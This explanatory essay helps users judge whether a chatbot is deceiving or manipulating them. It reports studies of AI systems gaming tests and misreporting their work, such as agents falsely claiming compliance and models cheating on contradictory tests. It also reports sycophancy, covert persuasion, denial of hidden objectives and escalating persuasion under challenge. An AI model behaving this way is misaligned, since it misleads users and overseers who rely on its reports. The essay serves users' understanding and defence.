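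Shen and colleagues point out that the methods may still be good at finding manipulative language, the task they were designed for. A reader can see through a reply full of flattery yet change her mind after reading a plainly worded one. Language models did better when the researchers gave them the transcript and the person's first rating and asked them to predict the second. Their predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46, but were typically off by about 20 points on the 100-point scale. The text of a conversation therefore contains some information about its influence, but much less than a user would need to judge her own case.

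### Noticing without a label

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People discussed it with one of three advisers running on GPT-4o: a neutral one, one with secret instructions to promote a harmful option, or one with the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics. In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either manipulative adviser and 13% of the time with the neutral one. In the financial problems, they did so about 60% of the time with the manipulative advisers, roughly twice as often as with the neutral one.

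Between 76% and 87% of people described the manipulative advisers as helpful. In the financial problems, 13% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the adviser had only a hidden aim, and 29% did when it also had a list of tactics. In the emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. Sabour and colleagues didn't ask about motives directly, so some people may have had suspicions they didn't mention. But the financial results suggest that people mainly noticed the tactics rather than the hidden aim. The hidden aim alone was enough to lead people to harmful choices, and adding the tactics didn't lead to more of them.

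In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked people whether they had noticed any bias. In their experiments, 2,012 keen readers chose an e-book to receive, without knowing that the researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to promote. When a chatbot listed the promoted books first but wasn't told to persuade, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was told to persuade, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% noticed any bias. When it was also told to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed, but the share who chose a promoted book fell to 40.7%.

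These results suggest, roughly, that a user's suspicion is moderately good evidence of active persuasion, but that a lack of suspicion is almost no evidence against it. They imply that about 10% of people noticed bias when the chatbot only listed the promoted books first. Suspicion was a little over twice as common under active persuasion, and about one and a half times as common under hidden persuasion. Suppose, for illustration, that a user thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be openly pushing products or only listing some first. If she feels suspicious, the probability that it is pushing them rises from 50% to about 70%. If she doesn't, it falls only to about 46%, or to about 49% if the persuasion in question is hidden rather than open.

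A warning helped these shoppers much less than it helped DISARM's users. When the researchers told people that the chatbot would promote some products and marked those books "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose a promoted book, a drop that was not statistically significant. The promoted books were chosen at random, so shoppers had little reason to think them worse than the others. DISARM's users, by contrast, were told that the chatbot had a harmful aim and shown which phrases served it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that disclosing an intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive. A warning may work best when it gives people a reason to think the advice is bad for them, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

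People can also misreport what they noticed. In the same transparency experiment, 150 of the 509 people who had seen no label saying they were talking to an AI later reported seeing one. Almost all of them knew it was an AI, so they may have inferred there had been a label.

People are much better at noticing manipulation when they are asked to look for it and have something to compare. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 young adults a manipulative reply beside a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios, and asked whether either felt manipulative. When a chatbot answered a question about bedroom lighting with unrequested product recommendations, 31 objected. A chatbot posing as a licensed counsellor alarmed 29, but only 17 picked out excessive flattery.

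Participants who missed the manipulation often mistook flattery for ordinary politeness. Others were concentrating on getting an answer, or trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. One participant found it "heart-warming" when a chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication, and had second thoughts only after reading the neutral reply. People who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at recognising the manipulation. The sample was small and nobody in it was over 29. The difficulty of recognising flattery still matters here, because a chatbot that agrees with a user's suspicion is also flattering her.

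A chatbot can mislead people without losing their trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argued for the theory with some people and against it with others. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. About 27% of its main factual claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of those against them. Yet trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for the conspiracy, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against. The two groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for being unbiased.

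The difference in trust is small. The statistical evidence for it was weaker in a second experiment, and one sentence about all four experiments combined reports it in the opposite direction. But trust should have fallen if people had sensed the falsehoods, and it did not fall in either group. People may have liked a chatbot that took their half-formed suspicion seriously. After another conversation corrected the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start, so they were willing to change their minds once they learned what was wrong.

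In all of these experiments, people talked to a persuasive chatbot about a topic the researchers had arranged. Covert persuasion may have far fewer opportunities in everyday use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a field experiment with 3,160 people who used a general-purpose chatbot. With some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation (0.36). The main obstacle was that 40% of the people it was meant to persuade never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy. A chatbot trying to make users doubt it might have more opportunities, since any answer could provide one, but the experiment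 didn't test this.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

It would be natural to blame inattention for these results. But the user in the simulations by Chandra and colleagues is attentive and perfectly rational, and a sycophantic chatbot can still mislead her. She wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and the truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

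1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each one points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot decides what to report. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise, it picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
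4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The simulated user started each conversation 50% confident that vaccines were dangerous. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if that confidence ever reached 99%.

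A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so she treats every claim as a randomly chosen fact. Each claim that vaccines are dangerous multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each claim that they are safe divides those odds by 1.5. To be 99% confident that they are dangerous, she needs odds of 99 to 1. She reaches that after hearing twelve more claims for danger than for safety, since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130. The chance that an impartial chatbot ever gives her twelve more is (2/3)¹², which is less than 1%.

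Sycophancy makes a user much more likely to become certain of a falsehood, because her opinions influence the replies. After a few claims that vaccines are dangerous, a simulated user voices that opinion more often and receives more support for it. The chatbot in the model supports whatever she said last and has no goal of convincing her of anything. When a chatbot always does this, her early statements largely determine what she ends up believing, which is why half of the simulated users became certain of the falsehood.

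A chatbot that never states a falsehood can have a similar effect by choosing which facts to report. If the user says vaccines are dangerous, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports her is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A fully selective chatbot would therefore support her mistake in 64% of its replies, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Costello and colleagues saw something similar in real people: when they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without that instruction.

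### Why moderate sycophancy fools an informed user

The informed user in the simulations knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often it is. She starts by treating every sycophancy rate as equally likely, then estimates the rate along with the safety of vaccines. As a result, she spirals much less often than the naive user at every sycophancy rate.

Suppose she knows the rate of sycophancy, π, exactly. The
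probability of an agreeing reply is then π + (1 − π) · 3/5 if her stated opinion is true, and π + (1 − π) · 2/5 if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the reply's likelihood ratio in favour of her opinion. The table, calculated from the model's settings, is for the chatbot that can invent claims.

| Sycophancy rate π | How often the chatbot agrees with a false opinion | Likelihood ratio of an agreeing reply |
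|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.50 |
| 0.3 | 58% | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 94% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |

The chatbot contradicts the user only when it is being impartial, so a reply that contradicts her keeps its full weight of 1.5 against her view at every rate below 1. An informed user should therefore give much more weight to disagreement than to agreement.

In the simulations, the user has to infer from the chatbot's replies how often it is sycophantic. An extremely sycophantic chatbot is easy to detect because it agrees with her both when she says that vaccines are dangerous and when she says that they are safe. She soon learns to ignore it, and her confidence stays near 50%. A moderately sycophantic chatbot contradicts her often enough to show that some of its replies are informative, so she keeps listening, and in some conversations she mistakes a series of sycophantic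 replies for factual ones. She spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 0.1 to 0.5, and the risk declined from 0.6 upwards. As an order-of-magnitude figure for real systems, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study that put the rate at 50 to 70% for several leading models of the time.

This pattern doesn't hold for the chatbot that reports only true facts. The informed user's risk kept rising with its sycophancy rate, and she spiralled more often than with the chatbot that could invent claims. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting facts is harder to detect statistically than inventing them. Even when the chatbot always selects in her favour, an agreeing reply is still evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.84 / 0.64, or about 1.3, so she has good reason to keep listening to it.

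Real people are likely to do worse than this ideal reasoner. Torres, for example, came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept believing much of what it told him.

### A limit on persuasion

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user's predicament to *Bayesian persuasion*, which the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow described in 2011. In the economists' example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to carry out but must report the result honestly.

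Suppose that 30 of 100 defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. With no investigation, she would convict nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that produces an incriminating result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so she convicts 60 people, half of them innocent. Her reasoning is correct, and she would have made the same decisions if the prosecutor had explained the scheme to her.

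But there is a limit to what the prosecutor can do. The judge is 50% confident of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages out at 30%, exactly where she started. This holds for any rational listener who understands how the speaker chooses what to tell her. If H is the hypothesis and m stands for each possible message, then

Σ P(m) · P(H | m) = P(H)

where the sum covers every message she might receive, including silence. A speaker can spread her beliefs out in a way that suits him, but he can't shift their average. If one message makes her more confident of H, some other message must make her less confident.

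The same reasoning explains why the informed user rarely spirals. If her initial assumptions about sycophancy rates are right, she is wrong at most 1% of the times she first becomes 99% confident of something. Chatbots with some sycophancy rates can mislead her more often than that, but only if others mislead her less often. The naive user has no such protection because she misunderstands how the chatbot chooses its replies. When it always agrees with her, she can be 99% confident and still have only an even chance of being right.

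The people in the DISARM experiment who saw no labels were in much the same position as the naive user. On average, their beliefs moved 15.3 points in the direction the chatbot argued for. If they had known that it would argue that way regardless of the facts, its doing so would have given them no reason to change their beliefs.

### When the hypothesis is "this system is deceiving me"

Chandra and colleagues do not apply their model to suspicions about the chatbot itself, but the same feedback could strengthen them. The chatbot could do this using only true facts. If a user says that it might be deceiving her, it could list facts such as its mistakes earlier in the conversation or its maker's commercial interests, and leave out everything that counts against the suspicion.

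In the original model, an informed user who notices that a chatbot agrees with everything learns to ignore what it tells her about vaccines. But if she is asking whether the chatbot is deceiving her, she may take its constant agreement as proof that it is, and become more suspicious. To avoid this, she has to distinguish the hypothesis that the chatbot tells people what they want to hear from the hypothesis that it has a hidden aim. Its agreement is good evidence for the first but may be no evidence for the second.

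The limit on persuasion also bears on the regress of doubt, which assumes that a system can give a user any doubt it chooses. Suppose that users think there is a 10% chance that their chatbot is deceiving them, and that they understand how deceptive and honest chatbots choose their replies. Even the most skilful persuader could bring at most 20% of these users to a 50% suspicion, and only by leaving the other 80% with no suspicion at all. It could bring only about 10% of them to a 99% suspicion. A deceptive chatbot couldn't lower everybody's suspicion either, because the average has to stay at 10%.

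Users of real chatbots know much less than this about how the replies are produced, so a persuader could exceed these limits with most of them. Users can still apply the rule behind the limits by writing down, before they ask a chatbot about its honesty, which replies would make them trust it less and which would make them trust it more. If every reply a user can think of would increase her suspicion, she has misjudged at least one of them.

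## What the system's own answer to an accusation is worth

A user who suspects a chatbot can ask it, "Are you manipulating me?" It may confess, deny the charge or offer evidence that it has been honest. Any of these replies helps her judge the chatbot only if trustworthy and untrustworthy systems give that reply at different rates.

A chatbot's confession is not evidence that it is untrustworthy if a trustworthy one would be just as likely to confess when accused. Suppose, for illustration, that untrustworthy chatbots and trustworthy but agreeable ones both confess with probability 0.9, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. If 10 chatbots in 100 are untrustworthy and users accuse all 100, they will get, on average, 9 confessions from the untrustworthy ones and 81 from the rest. A user with one of those 90 confessions still has a 10% chance of dealing with an untrustworthy chatbot, the same as before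 she asked. A denial would be equally useless, because both kinds deny with probability 0.1. More detail doesn't help if pressing either kind would have produced it, as Torres's pressing produced the detail about twelve victims.

Real systems are unlikely to match so exactly, and as with planted doubts, the difference could be evidence for or against the accusation. For instance, a company that gives its chatbot a secret aim will probably also tell it to deny having one. If it does, a confession would be slight evidence that there was no such aim.

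### False confessions and false denials

*AuditBench* is a set of tests built around models with deliberately implanted traits. *Did you lie?* (2026) put its questions to ordinary models that had not been trained to have those traits. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, confessed to four of the traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5 to 20% of the relevant questions. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen confessed to the same traits in 0 to 2.5%. Llama's confession to inventing citations may have been partly true, since ordinary models sometimes do this, but it confessed just as often to a trait involving animal welfare.

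These rates limit how much a confession can prove. Even if a guilty model always confessed, a false-confession rate of 20% would give a likelihood ratio of at most 5, and a rate of 2.5% would give at most 40. If a user's initial suspicion were 10%, for example, a confession would raise it to at most 36% in the first case and 82% in the second. A confession should therefore count for much more from some models than from others, but the user seldom knows the rate for the model she is using.

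A system with a hidden objective can easily deny having one. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 objectives and told it to keep them secret. In one task it acted as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it never admitted to one. Because it had been told to keep the secret, this doesn't show that chatbots lie of their own accord. But a user who suspects the deployer has given the system hidden instructions is worried about this same situation, so a denial should do little to reassure her.

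AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often report that everything went well, which is a kind of unprompted denial. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports of agents that had broken a rule while persisting with a task. Google's Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied after 12 of 20 violations, and Muse Glimmer 30B did so after 12 of 19. Models that broke the rules more often tended to disclose their violations less often.

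An AI system's report can mislead without containing a falsehood. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly, because a test contradicted the instructions. A model that cheated could truthfully report that all the tests passed. Three of the models cheated in 264 of 360 attempts and clearly explained the contradiction in only 72 of those 264. The other two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. Some models' reports are much more candid than others', at least on this kind of task.

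### What a change of answer shows

Chatbots have a reputation for backing down as soon as anyone objects. Much of that reputation comes from older work, such as a 2023 study by Philippe Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a user asked "Are you sure?"

Newer measurements vary too much between models for one figure to be useful. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged each of 14 models 2,310 times, with wording that ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim only 0.8% of the time, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so 40% of the time.

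The tone of a reply had little to do with whether the model changed its claim. The models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with her in 85% of replies. A third of all replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model still kept its original claim. The share of replies with an apology rose with the harshness of the challenge, from 22.5% for mild wording to 42.4% for strong wording. On the factual questions, about 96% of the first answers had been correct, so the models rarely had an error to apologise for. An apology may therefore depend more on how a user phrased her complaint than on whether she was right.

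A change of answer can be better evidence. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" One model, Qwen3-4B, initially got 66% of the questions right. After the challenge, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. It was therefore about 3.2 times as likely to change an answer that was wrong, and possibly more, since it may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones.

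The model needed longer replies to reconsider its answers. When Lee cut its replies off at 96 tokens (well under a hundred words), it corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 1.5. A user who demands a one-word answer may therefore lose most of the information a reversal would otherwise provide.

Whether a challenge improves a model's answers overall also depends on how good they were. If a is the share of first answers that were right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k the share of right answers that it abandons, the challenge raises accuracy only when

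a < c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B, the right-hand side is about 76%, so challenging the model helped, raising its accuracy by 5.7 points. A model that was already right 90% of the time and reacted the same way would get worse, because it would have more right answers to lose.

*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result: challenges that added no new information led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. In that case, a reversal would be a reason to go back to the first answer. The difference between short and long replies may explain some of the disagreement, but the models and questions vary too. A user who has no figures for her own model should look the answer up after a reversal rather than assume the second answer is correct.

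### When checking brings more persuasion

A chatbot may also respond to a challenge by arguing harder. Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried to check GPT-4's work. In the study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Steven Randazzo, Katherine Kellogg and four colleagues, the consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

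Published accounts give different numbers of participants. Walsh writes of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244, which is probably everyone who took part. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You* counts 132 validation attempts.

When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically added statistics and other information in its favour. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and transparency, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, it combined these appeals, showed calculations, claimed credibility and referred to what "we" had worked out together. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing financial data.

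Alnasser and colleagues found that newer models also apologised while keeping their claims. Downes, who criticised the GPT-4 study, pointed out that the model dated from 2023 and doubted that the business task had a correct answer. The second objection is more serious, because if several brands were reasonable choices, it was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend the one it had picked. To know whether its displays of evidence meant anything, one would have to compare how it defended good and bad recommendations. Skills4Good AI reports that pushback led to escalation in all 132 attempts. If so, escalation alone could not have helped a consultant tell good recommendations from bad ones.

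What a system shows in its own defence can still be useful if the user can check it. A consultant who recalculates a growth rate from the company's accounts learns whether the figure is right, however readily GPT-4 showed its working. Users can also check a named source, but only 12% of the replies that Alnasser and colleagues analysed named one, while 56% gave reasoning.

### What models can report about themselves

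Asking a model "Are you manipulating me?" assumes that it knows the answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge by asking models how often they would behave in certain ways and comparing the predictions with what they did. They used twelve model versions and nine sets of tests, which covered behaviours such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and cheating. The average correlation between a model's predictions and its behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrongly predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pushback, whatever the subject.

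Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking them about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28), and averaging other models' predictions about themselves worked better still (0.35). The models seem to have given a somewhat flattering description of AI assistants in general. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A user who wants to know how a chatbot might mislead her would do better to ask how chatbots mislead people than whether this one would.

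*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a similarly weak correlation, 0.09 on average, between the traits models ascribed to themselves and the traits people saw in their behaviour. Human raters and an automated judge agreed moderately well on the differences between models (0.51), which suggests that those differences were real.

Both studies concern general tendencies, whereas an accusation usually concerns one conversation, which the model can at least reread. Some evidence also suggests that models have access to facts about themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites experiments that causally linked models' self-reports to their internal states. But the best evidence that self-reports can be informative comes from models that researchers trained to report on themselves.

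Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and admitted it when asked. The training never mentioned hidden objectives, but afterwards the model almost always admitted to a hidden objective when it had one, and claimed one at most 1% of the time when it had none. An admission from this model would have a likelihood ratio close to 100, and a denial would be good evidence that it had no hidden objective. It still pursued its hidden objectives as successfully as before the training. When the researchers also gave it an innocent cover story, it used the story in 10 to 32% of interrogations.

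OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method, tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers the user and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the main answer. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Most of these failures happened because the model had misunderstood the instructions or had not recognised its mistake. OpenAI obtained the reports with a special system message, so the 4.4% figure doesn't apply to the reply a user gets by typing "confess" into an ordinary chat.

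Training can also produce detailed confessions to the wrong thing. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) worked with models that had implanted habits, such as adding a poisonous ingredient to fish recipes. They attached a small trained component, called an adapter, to make each model describe its own habit. Their adapters, trained separately for each model, described each of the seven habits correctly at least some of the time. An earlier adapter, meant to work on any model, was nearly perfect on some habits but missed others completely. On the ones it missed, more than 95% of the time it described habits the model didn't have.

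A model's report about itself can be excellent evidence if someone has measured how often that model gives true and false confessions on similar questions. Without those measurements, a bare confession or denial is very weak evidence.

### Better questions

A good question has an answer that the user can look up, though people in the DISARM experiment rarely asked for sources. Instead of asking whether the chatbot hid studies from her, Ruth could ask it to name the studies it left out. If she finds them, she learns something about the research whatever the chatbot's motives were, and if they don't exist, she knows its answer was false. For a coding agent, "Which tests did you change or work around?" is better than "Did the tests pass?", because an agent that cheated can truthfully answer yes to the second question.

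She can also test whether the chatbot would have accepted the opposite accusation. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) used a similar method on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In separate conversations, the user claimed, for example, that cats are better than dogs or that dogs are better than cats, and asked whether the model agreed. On 7 of 25 topics the model usually agreed with both sides, at an average rate of 93%. It didn't do this on firmly established facts, where it agreed with false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but usually rejected the reverse claim, so its agreement probably reflected a stable preference rather than flattery. Buchan didn't test accusations against the chatbot itself, which may work differently.

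Ruth could open two new conversations, with the chatbot's memory turned off so that it has no notes about her suspicion. In each she pastes the same summary of the research, followed by one of these prompts:

> I think this summary is biased in favour of lower speed limits. Is it? Explain your reasons, then name up to three published studies it should have included, with authors, journal and year. If you know of none, write "none".

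> I think this summary is biased against lower speed limits. Is it? Explain your reasons, then name up to three published studies it should have included, with authors, journal and year. If you know of none, write "none".

The prompts differ by only a few words, so any large difference between the replies probably comes from the accusation or from chance. Buchan repeated each claim 20 times because a model's replies vary. Three or four repetitions would give Ruth a rough idea of which.

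| "Biased in favour" | "Biased against" | What Ruth can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot agrees | The chatbot agrees | Its agreement tells her almost nothing |
| The chatbot agrees | The chatbot disagrees | Some evidence that the summary favours lower limits |
| The chatbot disagrees | The chatbot agrees | Some evidence that the summary is hostile to them |
| The chatbot disagrees | The chatbot disagrees | Some evidence of balance, unless the chatbot defends any text |

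The second prompt can add a lot of information, as some illustrative numbers show. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that the summary favours lower limits and a 70% chance that it is balanced. Suppose also that half of all chatbots agree with every accusation, while the other half accept true accusations 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. If the chatbot agrees with the first prompt, the probability of bias rises from 30% to 43%. If it then rejects the opposite accusation, the probability rises to 79%, because she has ruled out a chatbot that agrees with everything. If it accepts both accusations, the probability falls back to 32%.

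The pair of prompts is good at exposing sycophancy but much worse at exposing deliberate deception. A chatbot instructed to promote lower limits could reject the first accusation and accept the second every time Ruth repeated them, giving her a consistent but wrong answer. The named studies are more useful here because she can look for them in the journals' indexes, as she did with the 2014 article, and search for others that neither reply mentioned.

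## Checks that do not depend on the system

Ruth can look up a study in a journal's index, whose contents the chatbot does not control. This is an *outside check*, a test whose result the system under suspicion cannot control. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, went three weeks without a successful outside check.

The New York Times told Brooks's story in August 2025, and the full text is available from DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. In May, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over 21 days and 300 hours of conversation, it convinced him that he had invented a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting payments and private messages. It wrote real programs to test the idea, and when these made little progress it reported success anyway. He asked it more than 50 times for a reality check, and each time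 it told him the discovery was real. On its advice, he warned security professionals and government agencies. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks the others were silent because the findings were so serious.

Brooks finally described the work to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which he used for his job. Gemini put the chance that the discovery was real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He then confronted ChatGPT, which said after a long exchange that it wasn't real.

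The Times reporters gave Gemini and Claude short excerpts from Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT, fewer than 20 messages each time, and had them write the next reply. Both went along with the story at whatever point they took over, so better judgment alone doesn't explain why Gemini had helped Brooks. The reporters concluded that it helped because it received the whole story at once, in a first message, instead of building it up with him. A new chat with ChatGPT might have helped him as much.

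### Stop, and write the doubt down

The easiest thing a doubtful user can do is close the conversation, which keeps the system from shaping the doubt any further. Brooks made all 50 of his requests for a reality check to the same chatbot that was telling him the story, and when consultants challenged GPT-4's recommendations, it mostly tried to persuade them further.

A user who doubts the system should save a copy of the chat, because people are bad at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot. She should then write the doubt down as one claim, with the date, the message that prompted it and how likely she thinks the claim is to be true. She can use the same note if she later traces the doubt to its source.

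Ending the conversation prevents further influence, but it doesn't test whether the doubt is justified. The conversation may already have produced the doubt, and writing it down doesn't make it more likely to be true. Delay can also be dangerous. Someone who doubts the dose of a drug she is about to take should call a pharmacist first and make notes afterwards.

### Decide beforehand what would count

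Next, she writes down which results would raise the doubt and which would lower it. She should do this herself, away from the chat, because a system that helps design the test has some control over the result.

Brooks's letters to officials show what can go wrong without such a note. He would surely have taken an excited reply as confirmation, and ChatGPT gave him a reason to take silence as confirmation too. He would have found that reason harder to accept if he had written before the first email, "If no mathematician is interested within two weeks, I will think this less likely."

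A note like this prevents convenient reinterpretation, but it doesn't make a weak test stronger. Busy officials ignore most messages from strangers. Suppose they ignore 99% of false discoveries and 90% of genuine ones. Silence is then only 1.1 times as likely if the discovery is false as if it is genuine, so it should barely have changed Brooks's mind. An interested reply would have been ten times as likely if the discovery was genuine. Before running a check, a user can ask whether any likely result would change her mind much.

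### Look up one claim that matters

A user can check the claim her decision most depends on in a source she finds without the system, such as a library catalogue, the leaflet in a box of pills or an official website whose address she already knows. A reference supplied by the system is a poor substitute until she has read it. *Just Checking* (2025), a blog post on trust in AI, reports a finding by Li and Aral that people trust AI-written answers more when the answers include citations, even wrong or invented ones.

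*Chat but Verify*, a study by Liao and Sundar at Pennsylvania State University, measured how checking affects trust. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either chatty or plain, and it came with no prompt to check, a small icon warning of possible errors, a verification button that people had to click before going on, or an optional version of the same button.

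*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a university's account of a study, reports that people found a chatty assistant more credible, even when it was badly wrong. A warning icon alone was not enough to lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to verify. When clicking was optional, nearly half of people did.

People who choose to click may be more suspicious to begin with. *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more likely to verify information they already doubted, and that prompting them to verify did not make them do it more. The compulsory button partly avoids this problem, since nobody who got it had a choice. But the assistant gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept their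 trust in a true answer. The researchers also built both the assistant and its button, and a user who checks a company's chatbot with the company's own button still relies on the company.

Looking up a claim is a firmer test of whether it is true than anything the chatbot could add. The result is little evidence about the chatbot's other claims, and none about what it left out. The searcher can also make mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one made by an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, while doing research tasks for Epoch AI. In an experiment on other models, it set their text limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A user who misspells a journal's name and concludes that the chatbot invented the article has made the same kind of error. She can guard against it by first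 searching for an article she knows exists.

### Let chance pick the other claims

If she has time to check more claims, she should choose them at random. People tend to check the same kinds of claim, perhaps the first one in a reply or the most surprising one. A deceptive system that could predict her choices could be accurate on those claims and misleading on others. An honest system may show a milder version of this pattern if the people who graded its answers in training mostly checked the obvious points.

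Suppose, for illustration, that a reply contains twelve claims she could check, three of them false, and that she has time for four. If the system can predict which four, it can put the falsehoods among the other eight, and she will find nothing. If she draws the four by lot, the chance that she misses all three is

(9/12) · (8/11) · (7/10) · (6/9) ≈ 25%

so she catches at least one about 75% of the time. The system can't improve its odds by moving the falsehoods around. It can only include fewer of them. She should draw the lots after the reply is complete, with dice or numbered slips of paper and not with a number from the chatbot.

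The advice to check the most important claim first still holds, even though it makes the choice of check very predictable. A system that prepares for that check has to get the most important claim right, which is what the user needs.

Random checks work much less well when only one claim is false. If one of twelve claims is false, checking four at random would catch it only a third of the time. Random checks also don't help with claims the user has no way to check.

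### Ask again in a new session

Repeating the question in a new chat can be faster than a library search, but it is only partly an outside check because the suspected system still writes the answer.

A new chat works as a check only if it carries nothing over from earlier chats. Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University who reviewed Brooks's transcript, pointed out that because of ChatGPT's memory feature, "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh." The feature was on by default, so users had to turn it off to get a fresh chat.

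The question should also avoid suggesting an answer. "What is the usual adult dose of this drug?" is neutral, but "Isn't 40 milligrams too much?" encourages the chatbot to say yes. Some users ask for "brutally honest" criticism instead. *So You Think You’ve Awoken ChatGPT*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a critic who attacks everything is no more useful than one who praises everything. If the question is itself an accusation, the user can make the opposite accusation in a second new chat.

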